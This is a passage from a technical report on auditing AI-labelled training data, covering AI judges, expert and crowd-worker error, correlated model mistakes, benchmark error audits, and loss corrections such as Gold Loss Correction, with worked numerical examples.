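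The reason is easy to see with two classes. When two AIs disagree about whether a message is harmful, exactly one of them is wrong. If the second AI makes at least as many mistakes as the first, it is the one at fault in at least half of the disagreements, so at least half of the suspected errors are false alarms. The effect on 400 expert checks of a corpus with 9% wrong labels would be:

| Second AI's error rate | Mistakes it shares with the first AI | Equivalent random checks |
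|---:|---|---:|
| 9% | None | 730 |
| 9% | Half | 500 |
| 3% | None | 1,460 |
| 3% | All | 1,130 |

Two models trained on similar data probably share many mistakes, so for a judge of the same quality, the second row is more realistic than the first. A much better judge exceeds the limit of two even if the other model shares all its mistakes.

The theorem covers right-or-wrong verdicts, random samples and unbiased estimates, and a slightly weaker version covers judges that give continuous scores. It applies to crowd workers who stand in for experts as well as to AI judges. In experiments on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MT-Bench (open-ended tasks), Dorner and colleagues rarely cut the experts' work by more than half, and then only when leading models judged much weaker ones. For training data, a strong new model can therefore greatly help audit labels from an old or small one.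 If the best available model wrote the labels, no better model can check them, and the experts will have to do at least half the work they would have done alone.

### Trials on AI judges

Two studies from 2026 compare these methods on AI judges. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each setting, using datasets of 2,000 items with 20, 100 or 200 human labels and judges that were right on 60–80% of the items in each class. When the judge was equally accurate on both classes, the tuned method's intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of plain prediction-powered inference. When the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned method's.

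They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. Claude Opus 4 was compared with three rivals, 414 to 494 times each, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. The researchers revealed a random 10% of the human votes, estimated how often people preferred Claude, and repeated this with 1,000 different splits. For three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the 90% intervals based on uncorrected AI judgments never contained the true figure. The tuned method's intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for plain prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

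The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to use the human votes alone. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 revealed votes would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so it's doubtful that the AI judges added any precision. The judges predicted human preferences poorly. In the match-up with Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.2 picked Claude in 64% of the cases where people had picked Claude and in 50% of the cases where they hadn't. Correcting such a judge avoids a false conclusion, but an auditor could avoid it more simply by using only the human votes.

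Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to make estimates from few labels more accurate by accepting a little bias. Their method estimates the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate together with the quantity of interest, but only allows values within a plausible range calculated from the verified items. This keeps a few unusual items from distorting the estimate badly. In one test, they estimated the error rate of a small model that classified online comments as toxic or not, and treated its disagreements with a larger model as suspected errors. The new method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of *PPI++*, roughly the same improvement as checking 10% more items. Dividing the comments into strata by the judge's confidence increased the reduction to as much as 23%. In another test, which estimated the share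 of a chatbot's answers that were unsafe, the stratified version reduced the squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

Some of this gain could turn into a loss with more data, because the bias from a wrong assumed range doesn't shrink as the sample grows, while the random error of an unbiased method does. The paper's theory covers only fixed values for the judge's error rates, but the practical method calculates a range from the same items it then uses for the estimate. The method seems sensible for a best guess from a few dozen labels. For an error rate that other people will rely on, an unbiased estimate and its interval are easier to defend.

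### A corrected average can hide a wrong pattern

An auditor may also want to know how the harmful messages are distributed, for example whether they are becoming more common over time. Correcting for the checker's overall error rates does not answer this and can make the answer worse.

Yue and Vance found that Haiku mistakes direct address for toxicity. Across 1.25 million news comments, it flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. People say "you" more often deep in a conversation, where they are answering each other. The share of toxic comments rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points according to the crowd's labels.

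The textbook correction divides the measured trend by the checker's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, the same divisor as in Rogan–Gladen. For Haiku this divisor is about 0.46, so the correction increases the false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. The correction would be right if Haiku were equally likely to flag any non-toxic comment, because such errors only flatten a real trend. But Haiku's errors depend on the comment's content and vary with the depth of the conversation, so they create a false trend, which the division enlarges.

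Converting each of the checker's scores into a calibrated probability fails in the same way. In simulated audits of trends like this one, Yue and Vance calibrated the scores of various AI labellers on a random sample and applied the calibration to every comment. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 21% of audits with 250 verified comments, and in only 5% with 8,000, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. The auditor in the running example would make the same mistake by assuming that 75% of the messages labelled harmful in each forum are actually harmful, when 75% is only the average for the whole corpus.

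What works is to apply the subtraction to the trend itself: calculate it from predicted labels, measure on verified comments how far the predictions distort it, and remove the distortion. Yue and Vance do this with a procedure that also chooses which comments to verify. It favours those that influence the trend most and are hardest to predict, and weights each by its known chance of selection. Their simulations show how many labels this takes:

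| Verified comments | Typical margin for the trend, in points per reply level |
|---:|---:|
| 250 | ±1.34 |
| 1,000 | ±0.54 |
| 8,000 | ±0.16 |

Haiku's trend and the crowd's differ by 1.05 points per level, so 1,000 verified comments are typically enough to reject Haiku's, but 250 are not. Even with 8,000, an audit cannot distinguish the slight fall in the crowd's labels from no change. *PPI++* with a plain random sample gave intervals about 1.4 times as wide for this trend. It did worse at estimating how toxicity varies with conversation length, because that calculation heavily weights comments in short conversations, and a small random sample contains few of them. With 250 labels, its 95% intervals contained the truth in only 55% of audits in the worst case.

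## Errors by the verifiers, crowd workers and AI labellers

The experts in the running example disagreed with 36 of the AI's 400 labels, and the calculations so far have counted all 36 as AI errors. If the experts mislabel a random 3% of messages, the AI's true error rate is probably about 6.4% instead of 9%, and about 11 of the 36 disputed labels are correct.

With only two classes, an expert's mistake makes a correct label look wrong and a wrong label look correct. Correct labels are far more common, so the mistakes mostly add false errors. If the AI's true error rate is p and the experts' is e, then

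measured error rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Solving for p with a measured rate of 9% and e = 3% gives (0.09 − 0.03)/0.94 = 6.4%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the experts in place of the AI. The distortion is worse for cleaner corpora:

| True error rate | Measured by experts who are wrong 3% of the time | Share of apparent errors that are the experts' own |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 3.9% | 75% |
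| 6.4% | 9.0% | 31% |
| 9% | 11.5% | 24% |
| 20% | 21.8% | 11% |

When these experts check a corpus with 1% wrong labels, almost 4% of the labels appear wrong. The acceptance plan described earlier, which checks 132 items and allows at most three errors, should pass such a corpus 96% of the time, but with these experts it would pass it less than a quarter of the time.

An error rate of 3% is realistic for experts. The two people who checked Gemini's labels for Mishra and colleagues answered a yes-or-no question about each item and disagreed on 7.4% of the items. If every item has a right answer, one of them was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 3.7%. Their mistakes could therefore account for much of the error rate they measured for Gemini.

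The correction depends heavily on the error rate the auditor assumes for the experts. In the running example, the corrected rate is 8.2% if they are wrong 1% of the time and 4.4% if they are wrong 5% of the time. The correction also assumes that the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Experts in a hurry may overlook the same disguised requests as the AI, and the wrong labels then pass as correct. If the experts are wrong about 3% of messages and the auditor knows nothing more, the true rate behind a measured 9% could be anywhere from 6% (every expert mistake falls on a correct label) to 12% (every expert mistake hides a wrong one).

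The cheapest remedy is to show the 36 disputed messages to a second expert. This removes nearly all of the 11 false errors if the two experts' mistakes are independent. It can't reveal wrong labels that the first expert approved, so the auditor should mix in a random sample of the other 364 messages, without telling the second expert which messages were disputed.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they assess a new test or a junior doctor. Walter and Irwig warn against the temptation to assume that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, because this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

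### Mistakes and disagreements

A second expert can correct a careless mistake, but some messages have no single correct label. One careful reader may take "I could kill my brother" as a threat, while another may take it as a figure of speech.

The pattern of disagreements can suggest whether they come from random slips or from different standards. The two people in the study by Mishra and colleagues disagreed on about 78 of 1,050 items, and one marked 58 more items harmful than the other. So the same person said "harmful" in about 68 of the disagreements, and the other person did in only about 10. Random slips by two equally careful people would have split about evenly. The lopsided split suggests that one of them had a stricter standard.

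People disagree about some items no matter how many of them an auditor asks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used ChaosNLI, a collection for studying disagreement in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In a sample of 1,000 items, at least 80% of the people chose the same label for only 179. Ordinary corpora are probably less contentious, but where opinion is split, a small panel's verdict depends partly on chance. If 60% of qualified people would call a message harmful, the majority of a three-person panel will call it harmless 35% of the time, and two such panels will contradict each other 46% of the time.

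An auditor can reduce this problem by asking a narrower question. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) showed medical crowd workers photographs of skin diseases and asked whether the diagnosis attached to each was "clearly wrong", so that borderline diagnoses would not count as errors. The paper reports that this kind of question gives markedly different results from asking people to label the items again. Even so, the workers agreed less about wrong diagnoses than about duplicate or off-topic pictures.

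The auditor can also report two error rates. If a panel reviews the 36 disputed messages and finds 22 clear mistakes and 14 on which reasonable people differ, the corpus has about 5.5% clear errors, and up to 9% by the original experts' standard. Engineers can fix the clear errors, but somebody has to decide what the filter should block to resolve the others.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

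If several labellers have labelled every message, we can estimate how accurate each of them is from their agreements and disagreements. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to do this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working on patient records, in which different observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one.

Their model gives each labeller an error matrix, the same kind of table that can later be used to correct training. It also includes an overall share for each class and a hidden true class for every item. Neither the true classes nor the error matrices are known, so the method starts with a guess at the classes, such as the majority vote. It counts each labeller's errors against that guess, uses the resulting error matrices to work out the probable true classes, and repeats the two steps.

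Suppose the current estimates are that 20% of messages are harmful and that three labellers perform as follows:

| Labeller | Harmful messages labelled harmful | Harmless messages labelled harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ann | 80% | 5% |
| Ben | 70% | 10% |
| Cleo | 90% | 20% |

Ann and Ben label a message harmful, and Cleo labels it harmless. The method multiplies the probability of each class by the probability of those three votes:

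harmful: 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.0112

harmless: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.0032

The probability that the message is harmful is therefore 0.0112/(0.0112 + 0.0032), or 78%. After calculating this probability for every message, the method recalculates the error matrices. This message counts as 0.78 of a harmful message that Cleo missed, and as 0.22 of a harmless one that Ann and Ben wrongly flagged. The method then uses the new matrices to recalculate the probabilities, and repeats both calculations until the numbers stop changing. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, calls them the E-step and the M-step in the documentation for its version.

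Three labellers and two classes give eight possible combinations of votes. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. This is enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns: two error rates for each labeller and the share of harmful messages. But the model would fit the votes equally well if every true class were reversed and every labeller were usually wrong, so the auditor must also assume that the labellers are mostly right.

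Two labellers supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns, which are each labeller's two error rates and the share of harmful messages. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this problem for pairs of medical tests by applying both tests to two populations with different rates of the disease. The second population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its share of ill people, so there are six numbers for six unknowns. An auditor could do the same with two AI labellers and two forums, one of which has more harmful messages. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) points out that the method assumes each test is equally accurate in both populations. The method would fail if the forum with more harmful messages also had more disguised requests.

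*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran the Dawid–Skene method on the labels of two AI classifiers and used 400 human-labelled items to set the starting values. The votes of two labellers on a single corpus can't determine their error matrices for any number of classes, so the method's result depends partly on the starting values and other settings.

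Both Dawid–Skene and Hui–Walter multiply the labellers' probabilities together, as in the example above. This is correct only if the labellers' errors are independent given the truth. Among harmful messages, for instance, Ben must be no more likely to miss the ones Ann missed than the ones she caught. If some messages are hard for everyone, the assumption is false.

### Three AIs with the same blind spot

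Suppose 200 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and 80 of those are disguised requests. Three AI labellers treat these 80 exactly like harmless messages. Each labeller also makes a random error on 2% of messages.

The resulting votes look just like those from a corpus with 120 harmful messages and three excellent labellers. Dawid–Skene would reach that conclusion, as would any other method that uses only the votes and assumes independent errors.

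| | Truth | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful messages | 200 | 120 |
| Share of harmful messages that each AI catches | 60% | 98% |
| Error rate of each AI | 9.7% | 2% |

When all three AIs label a message harmless, the method estimates the chance that it is harmful at about one in a million, but the true chance is one in eleven. Hui–Walter would be wrong in the same way with two of these AIs and two forums.

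Replacing an AI with a better labeller doesn't necessarily help. If the replacement is a person who recognises disguised requests and makes random slips on 5% of messages, the method still estimates that the other two AIs are wrong 2% of the time. It estimates that she is wrong 12% of the time, because it counts nearly all the disguised requests she catches as false alarms. She actually makes about half as many mistakes as either AI. Torrance (1994) studied how dependent errors of this kind affect estimates of the accuracy of medical tests in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*.

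Shared errors can lead to the wrong label even when the auditor knows exactly how accurate each labeller is. Suppose harmful and harmless messages are equally common. Two AIs that are each right 80% of the time label a message harmful, and a third that is right 90% of the time labels it harmless. If all three make errors independently, the odds are 16 to 9 that the message is harmful, because each of the first two labels multiplies the odds of harm by four and the third divides them by nine. But if the first two AIs always give the same answer, their labels should count only once, and the odds are 9 to 4 that the message is harmless. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a less extreme example, in which two of three AIs only tend to give the same answer, and assuming independence still produces the wrong label.

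A small verified sample is enough to reveal the blind spot. If experts who recognise disguised requests read 50 random messages, there is a 98% chance that they will see at least one of the 80.

### Testing crowd workers with gold questions

Gold questions are items with known answers that a researcher mixes into a crowd worker's tasks. The researcher can then measure each worker's accuracy without relying on agreement with other workers. For the CleanPatrick dataset, Gröger and colleagues prepared a few hundred gold items for each task. They used these items to train the 933 workers, give them immediate feedback and remove those who were careless or hostile.

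*Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, 2018) turns workers' results on gold questions into weights. In the simplest version, a worker's score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of gold questions. A worker with 18 right answers out of 20 scores 0.8, and someone who guesses scores about 0. A later version also uses workers with strongly negative scores by reversing their labels, since someone who is nearly always wrong on yes-or-no questions has probably misunderstood the instructions or is sabotaging the task.

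Outside information matters most when a crowd contains many bad workers. In simulations by Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, the accuracy of majority voting and Dawid–Skene fell steeply once the share of bad workers became too high. If most workers are usually wrong, a method that assumes they are usually right will label the good workers as bad and the bad workers as good, and only outside information can correct this error.

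The number of gold questions each worker needs depends on what the researcher wants to know:

- Ten are enough to exclude most people who guess. With a pass mark of eight, only 5% of guessers pass, and 7% of workers who are right 90% of the time fail.
- Twenty give a rough idea of a worker's accuracy. If the worker gets 18 right, the 95% interval runs from 70% to 97%.
- Distinguishing a worker who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time takes more than 100, if the test should fail at most 5% of the better workers and pass at most 10% of the worse ones.

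Few workers label enough messages to justify 100 gold questions each, so gold questions are good for removing guessers but poor for ranking competent workers. The experts don't need to prepare new questions for every worker, because the 400 verified messages could serve as a shared pool from which each worker gets 20. The researcher should pick ten harmful and ten harmless messages, because a random 20 would contain only about four harmful ones, too few to show whether the worker recognises them.

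The choice of gold questions can also make workers look more accurate than they are. For two of the tasks, Gröger and colleagues took their gold questions from items on which the experts were unanimous. Those answers are trustworthy, but the items are probably easier than average, so a worker's score on them will overstate accuracy on the rest of the corpus. If all the workers overlook disguised requests, the test won't detect this unless it includes some.

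### When crowd workers use AI

A worker can also pass by asking an AI. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that crowd workers had used AI models to produce 33–46% of their summaries of medical abstracts. The estimate combined the workers' keystroke records with a classifier that distinguishes human summaries from AI-written ones. It came from a single task with 16 abstracts, but a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at around 30% on a summarising task when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

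Both studies are three years old and cover writing tasks, where AI saves a worker far more time than it does on a yes-or-no label. AI use among today's labellers could be much lower, or it could be higher because the models have improved.

The follow-up found that the AI-assisted summaries were good but similar to one another. For an audit, the similarity matters more than the quality. If 30% of workers ask the same AI, then for 22% of messages at least two of the three workers will have done so, and the majority vote will be the AI's answer. Gold questions won't reveal this, because workers who use the AI will score as well as it does.

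### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Using AIs from different companies doesn't make their errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

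Kohli measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the 1,000 ChaosNLI items, with the majority of the 100 people as the truth. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula for clustered samples from earlier in this report converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

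9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the effective number of independent votes above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. This number measures the independent information in the votes rather than their accuracy, so a panel of nine isn't necessarily as accurate as two good labellers. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%.

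All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% on this dataset, slightly below a simple majority vote, and 89.5% on another, where the majority vote scored 88.7%.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of AI answers and asked which was better. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for such judgements, the models were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, their three votes were worth 1.4 independent ones.

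However, errors in the answer key could produce the same result. When the key is wrong on a pair, good judges will all contradict it, which looks like a shared mistake. Suppose the key were wrong on 5% of the pairs and each AI made independent errors on 3%. The AIs would then appear to be right 92% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.59, which is almost exactly what Hossain and colleagues found. They tested the effect of wrong answers in the key, but on a panel of ten smaller models. Those models were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so having a few more answers wrongly marked as errors hardly changed the correlation.

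This objection applies less to Kohli's data, because the majority answer of 100 people is unlikely to be a careless error. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. So AI models share real mistakes, but the figure for the newest ones is uncertain until somebody measures it against a more reliable answer key.

Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel more diverse but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

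An auditor can't detect shared errors from the votes alone. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues chose a fifth of the pairs, all ones where a group of similarly biased models favoured the correct answer, and reversed the answers so that the group's choice became wrong. The majority vote became less reliable, yet the correlation between the models' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent. Measuring shared errors requires verified items, but not very many. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilised after about 200 verified items.

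### Benchmarks that experts had already checked

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, are checked more carefully than almost any training corpus, but two audits from 2026 still found many errors in them.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. In each, an AI reads a description of a software fault and changes the code to fix it, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 of the 500, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138.

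Most of the flawed problems had tests that reject correct solutions. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that names the function differently will fail. A reviewer can easily miss this because the original solution passes the tests. To notice the flaw, a reviewer has to imagine other correct solutions, and three reviewers who all start from the same solution may well miss the same flaw.

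The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests should be common among those. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a lower bound because the other 362 may also have flaws. Tests that are too lenient would help a model pass, and so would having seen the solution in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from the description, and that all the leading models it tested had seen at least some of the problems or solutions. Reviewing a random 100 of the 362 would give an estimate for the whole benchmark.

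The other case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its early error estimate did come from a random sample. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and others then reviewed a random subsample. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that about 1 in 20 of the problems in the subsample had errors that needed correcting.

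In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A human review followed, and the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

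The most likely main reason for the difference between 5% and 42% is that the earlier reviewers missed most of the errors. If the share of wrong problems was the same in 2024, they caught about one error in eight. Chance in the sampling can't explain the difference, because if 42% of the problems had been wrong in 2024, even a sample of 20 would have contained one error or none about once in 3,500 tries. The benchmark also grew and changed in the meantime, and the 42% may include smaller faults that the earlier reviewers wouldn't have counted.

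A hard problem can take a specialist hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who only reads the solution can easily accept a wrong step. The experts in the running example overstated the error rate because they sometimes objected to correct labels, but on hard material verifiers are more likely to approve something wrong, which makes the measured error rate too low. When experts disagree with a strong AI on such material, the auditor shouldn't assume that the experts are right, and should have someone work through the problem again from the beginning.

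## Measuring which labels are confused and correcting training for it

Engineers can correct a filter's training for the AI's mistakes without finding any of the wrong labels, as long as they know how often the AI mistakes each class for the other. The verified sample in the running example has already supplied these rates, as the AI's sensitivity of 78.9% and specificity of 93.8%. Together with the matching shares of mistakes, they make up the *error matrix*:

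| True class | AI label: harmful | AI label: harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Harmful** | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| **Harmless** | 6.2% | 93.8% |

With ten classes, the matrix has ten rows and ten columns, and each row adds up to 100%. One cell might show the share of trucks labeled "automobile". The matrix is also called a noise transition matrix or corruption matrix, and some papers swap the rows and columns.

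The top row is much less certain than the bottom one. The 78.9% is estimated from 76 messages and has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, while the 6.2% is estimated from 324 and has a standard error of 1.3 points. The rarest class therefore determines how large the sample must be. Reducing the standard error from 4.7 points to 2 would take about 416 harmful messages, and finding that many would mean checking nearly 2,200 random messages, or about 35 hours of work.

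Checking extra messages that the AI labelled harmful distorts the confusion matrix unless the counts are reweighted. Suppose experts check 200 messages with each label and find 150 harmful ones among those labelled harmful and 10 among those labelled harmless. By a raw count, the AI caught 150 of 160 harmful messages, or 94%. But each checked message labelled harmful represents 110 in the corpus, and each one labelled harmless represents 390. Weighting for this lowers the figure to 81%. This estimate is also no more precise than one from a random sample of the same size, because most of the uncertainty comes from the few harmful messages found among those labelled harmless.

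### Forward and backward correction

A harm filter outputs a probability that a message is harmful. Training adjusts the filter to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the filter gave to the label in the corpus.

*Forward correction* puts the error matrix between the model and the loss. The model predicts the true class, the matrix turns this into a prediction of the AI's label, and the loss compares that prediction with the label in the corpus. A model that is 90% sure a message is harmful should expect the label "harmful" with probability

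0.90 × 78.9% + 0.10 × 6.2% = 72%

If the label is "harmless" instead, the ordinary loss is −ln(0.10) = 2.3, and the corrected loss is −ln(0.28) = 1.3. The penalty is smaller because the matrix accounts for the AI labeling a fifth of harmful messages "harmless".

Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 near-copies of one threat, and the AI labelled 789 of them harmful. Ordinary training would teach the model that this threat has a 78.9% chance of being harmful. With forward correction, the model learns that the chance is 100%, because the matrix predicts that exactly 78.9% of truly harmful messages will be labelled harmful. After training, engineers remove the matrix so that the filter predicts the true class. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this step for networks where the matrix is an extra layer.

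In the running example, the correction would change few of the filter's decisions. A model trained on the raw labels gives 50% to a message whose true chance of being harmful is 60%, so a filter that blocks at 50% would let through messages that are between 50% and 60% likely to be harmful. Forward correction fixes those decisions and leaves the clear cases unchanged. If the AI made both kinds of mistake at the same rate, the filter would decide even the borderline cases correctly without correction. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, point out that a flexible model with enough data needs no correction for such symmetric errors. They expected corrections to help in practice because real datasets are finite.

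*Backward correction* changes the loss instead of the prediction. It multiplies the losses for the two possible labels by the inverse of the error matrix. For a message labelled harmful, the corrected loss is

1.29 × (loss if harmful) − 0.29 × (loss if harmless)

and for one labelled harmless it is

1.08 × (loss if harmless) − 0.08 × (loss if harmful)

The corrected loss, averaged over the labels the AI might give, equals the ordinary loss on the true labels. Suppose a message is harmful and the model is 90% sure of that. The corrected loss is −0.53 if the AI labelled the message harmful and 2.49 if it didn't. The AI labels harmful messages correctly 78.9% of the time, so the average is about 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label.

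Patrini and colleagues proved that backward correction gives the right average loss for every possible model. Their guarantee for forward correction covers only the model that minimises the loss, but forward correction did better in their experiments. Backward correction divides by 0.73, the same number as in the Rogan–Gladen formula, and this divisor shrinks as the AI becomes less accurate. If the AI caught 60% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 40% of harmless ones, the divisor would be 0.2 and the weights would be 3 and −2. An error of five percentage points in either rate would then change the divisor by a quarter. The negative weights also let a network that memorises individual messages reduce its loss without limit by becoming ever more certain of their labels. Patrini and colleagues suggest blending the matrix with one that assumes no errors before inverting it, which makes the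 correction milder.

Forward correction can work with a rough matrix. If the AI really caught only 69.5% of harmful messages, two standard errors below the measured rate, the corrected model would estimate about a 44% chance of harm for a message whose true chance is 50%. For a filter of this kind, 400 verified messages are probably enough.

### Gold Loss Correction

The AI in the running example labelled all 400 verified messages, so the auditor can fill in the matrix by counting. In many datasets the verified items come from elsewhere and have no noisy label. Hendrycks and colleagues designed Gold Loss Correction for that situation. It has three steps:

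1. Train a classifier on the corpus with its noisy labels, so that it learns to predict the label that the labeller would give.
2. Run this classifier on the trusted items. For each true class i, average the probabilities it gives to each label j over the trusted items of that class. These averages form row i of the matrix.
3. Train a new model on both sets together, with the ordinary loss on trusted items and forward correction on the others.

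Written as a formula, with A_i for the set of trusted items of class i, the estimate in step 2 is

Ĉ_ij = (1/|A_i|) × Σ p̂(label j | x), summed over the items x in A_i

The derivation begins with an exact statement. The chance that an item of class i carries the label j is the average, over all items of that class, of each item's own chance of carrying it:

p(label j | class i) = ∫ p(label j | class i, x) p(x | class i) dx

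The trusted items of class i represent all items of that class. The classifier's output replaces the first term under the integral, but the classifier takes only the item as input, not its true class. This substitution is valid if, once the item is known, its true class gives no further information about the label.

This assumption is usually reasonable, because a labeller who reads a message doesn't know the right answer. Hendrycks and colleagues also prove that it holds whenever each item has exactly one true class. It could fail if a moderator looked at the senders' history before labelling their messages. The history could affect both the label and whether the message is really a threat, but a classifier given only the text couldn't account for that connection.

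Averaging the classifier's probabilities matters because counting only its top choice for each trusted item can hide misses. If the classifier gives every harmful message a 79% chance of the label "harmful", its top choice is always "harmful", and a matrix built from those counts shows no misses.

### How well it worked

Hendrycks and colleagues published their tests in 2018, using networks that are small and old by today's standards. One dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They trusted the labels of 5% of the images, or about 250 per class, and corrupted a share of the rest, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. In the "flip" tests, the corrupted labels in each class all changed to one other class. In the "uniform" tests, they were spread evenly over all classes. The score is the area under the curve of test error against the share corrupted, which is roughly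 the average error in percent.

| Training method | Flipped labels | Uniform errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| All labels, no correction | 53.3 | 31.9 |
| Trusted images alone | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| Forward correction, matrix from noisy labels alone | 38.6 | 9.1 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 6.6 | 9.0 |

The trusted images helped a great deal in the flip tests and almost not at all in the uniform ones. If 70% of cats are labeled "dog", a model trained on those labels will call cats dogs, and detecting the mistake takes a few hundred trusted cats because the noisy labels alone can't expose it. Even when every cat is labeled "dog", the labels still separate cats from other animals, so the matrix can map them back to the correct classes. With uniform errors, the right label stays the most common one in each class until the labels carry almost no information, so a matrix estimated from the noisy labels works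 just as well.

Much of the advantage therefore comes from corpora where most labels are wrong. A corpus with 9% wrong labels is at the low end of the range, so it has less to correct.

Another test used AI-generated labels. The researchers briefly trained an image classifier, flattened its predicted probabilities to make mistakes more common, and then drew labels at random according to those probabilities. Only 40% of these labels were right.

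| Trusted share of CIFAR-10 | Error without correction | Error with Gold Loss Correction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| 5% | 27.1% | 21.9% |
| 10% | 25.9% | 19.2% |

With 1% trusted data, the gain was only 1.4 points. The uncorrected model was already much more accurate than its labels, which Hendrycks and colleagues took as a sign that the labels had little bias.

This test is closer to real AI labelling than the flip test. In the flip test, a program changed the true class at a fixed rate, so one matrix described the errors completely. The weak classifier labelled each picture from the image alone, without being given the true class, so its mistakes depended on what the picture showed. Its labels exactly satisfy the independence assumption behind the matrix estimate, but they violate forward correction's assumption that every item of a class has the same chance of each wrong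 label.

Even so, the weak classifier was probably an easier test of the method than a modern AI labeller would be. Its labels were random draws, so two similar pictures often got different wrong labels, and the mistakes partly cancelled out. An AI that always gives its most likely answer tends to make the same mistake on all similar messages.

Gold Loss Correction modestly improved accuracy on real label errors. Clothing1M contains a million pictures from online shops with labels taken from the web, and people have checked the labels of 50,000 of them. Gold Loss Correction reached 80.7% accuracy using all the checked pictures, compared with 79.0% for forward correction with a matrix estimated from the noisy labels.

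When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced their estimated matrix with the true one in a flip test with 100 classes and about 25 trusted images per class, the score improved by only one point. But for Patrini and colleagues, who had no verified labels, estimating the matrix was the main obstacle.

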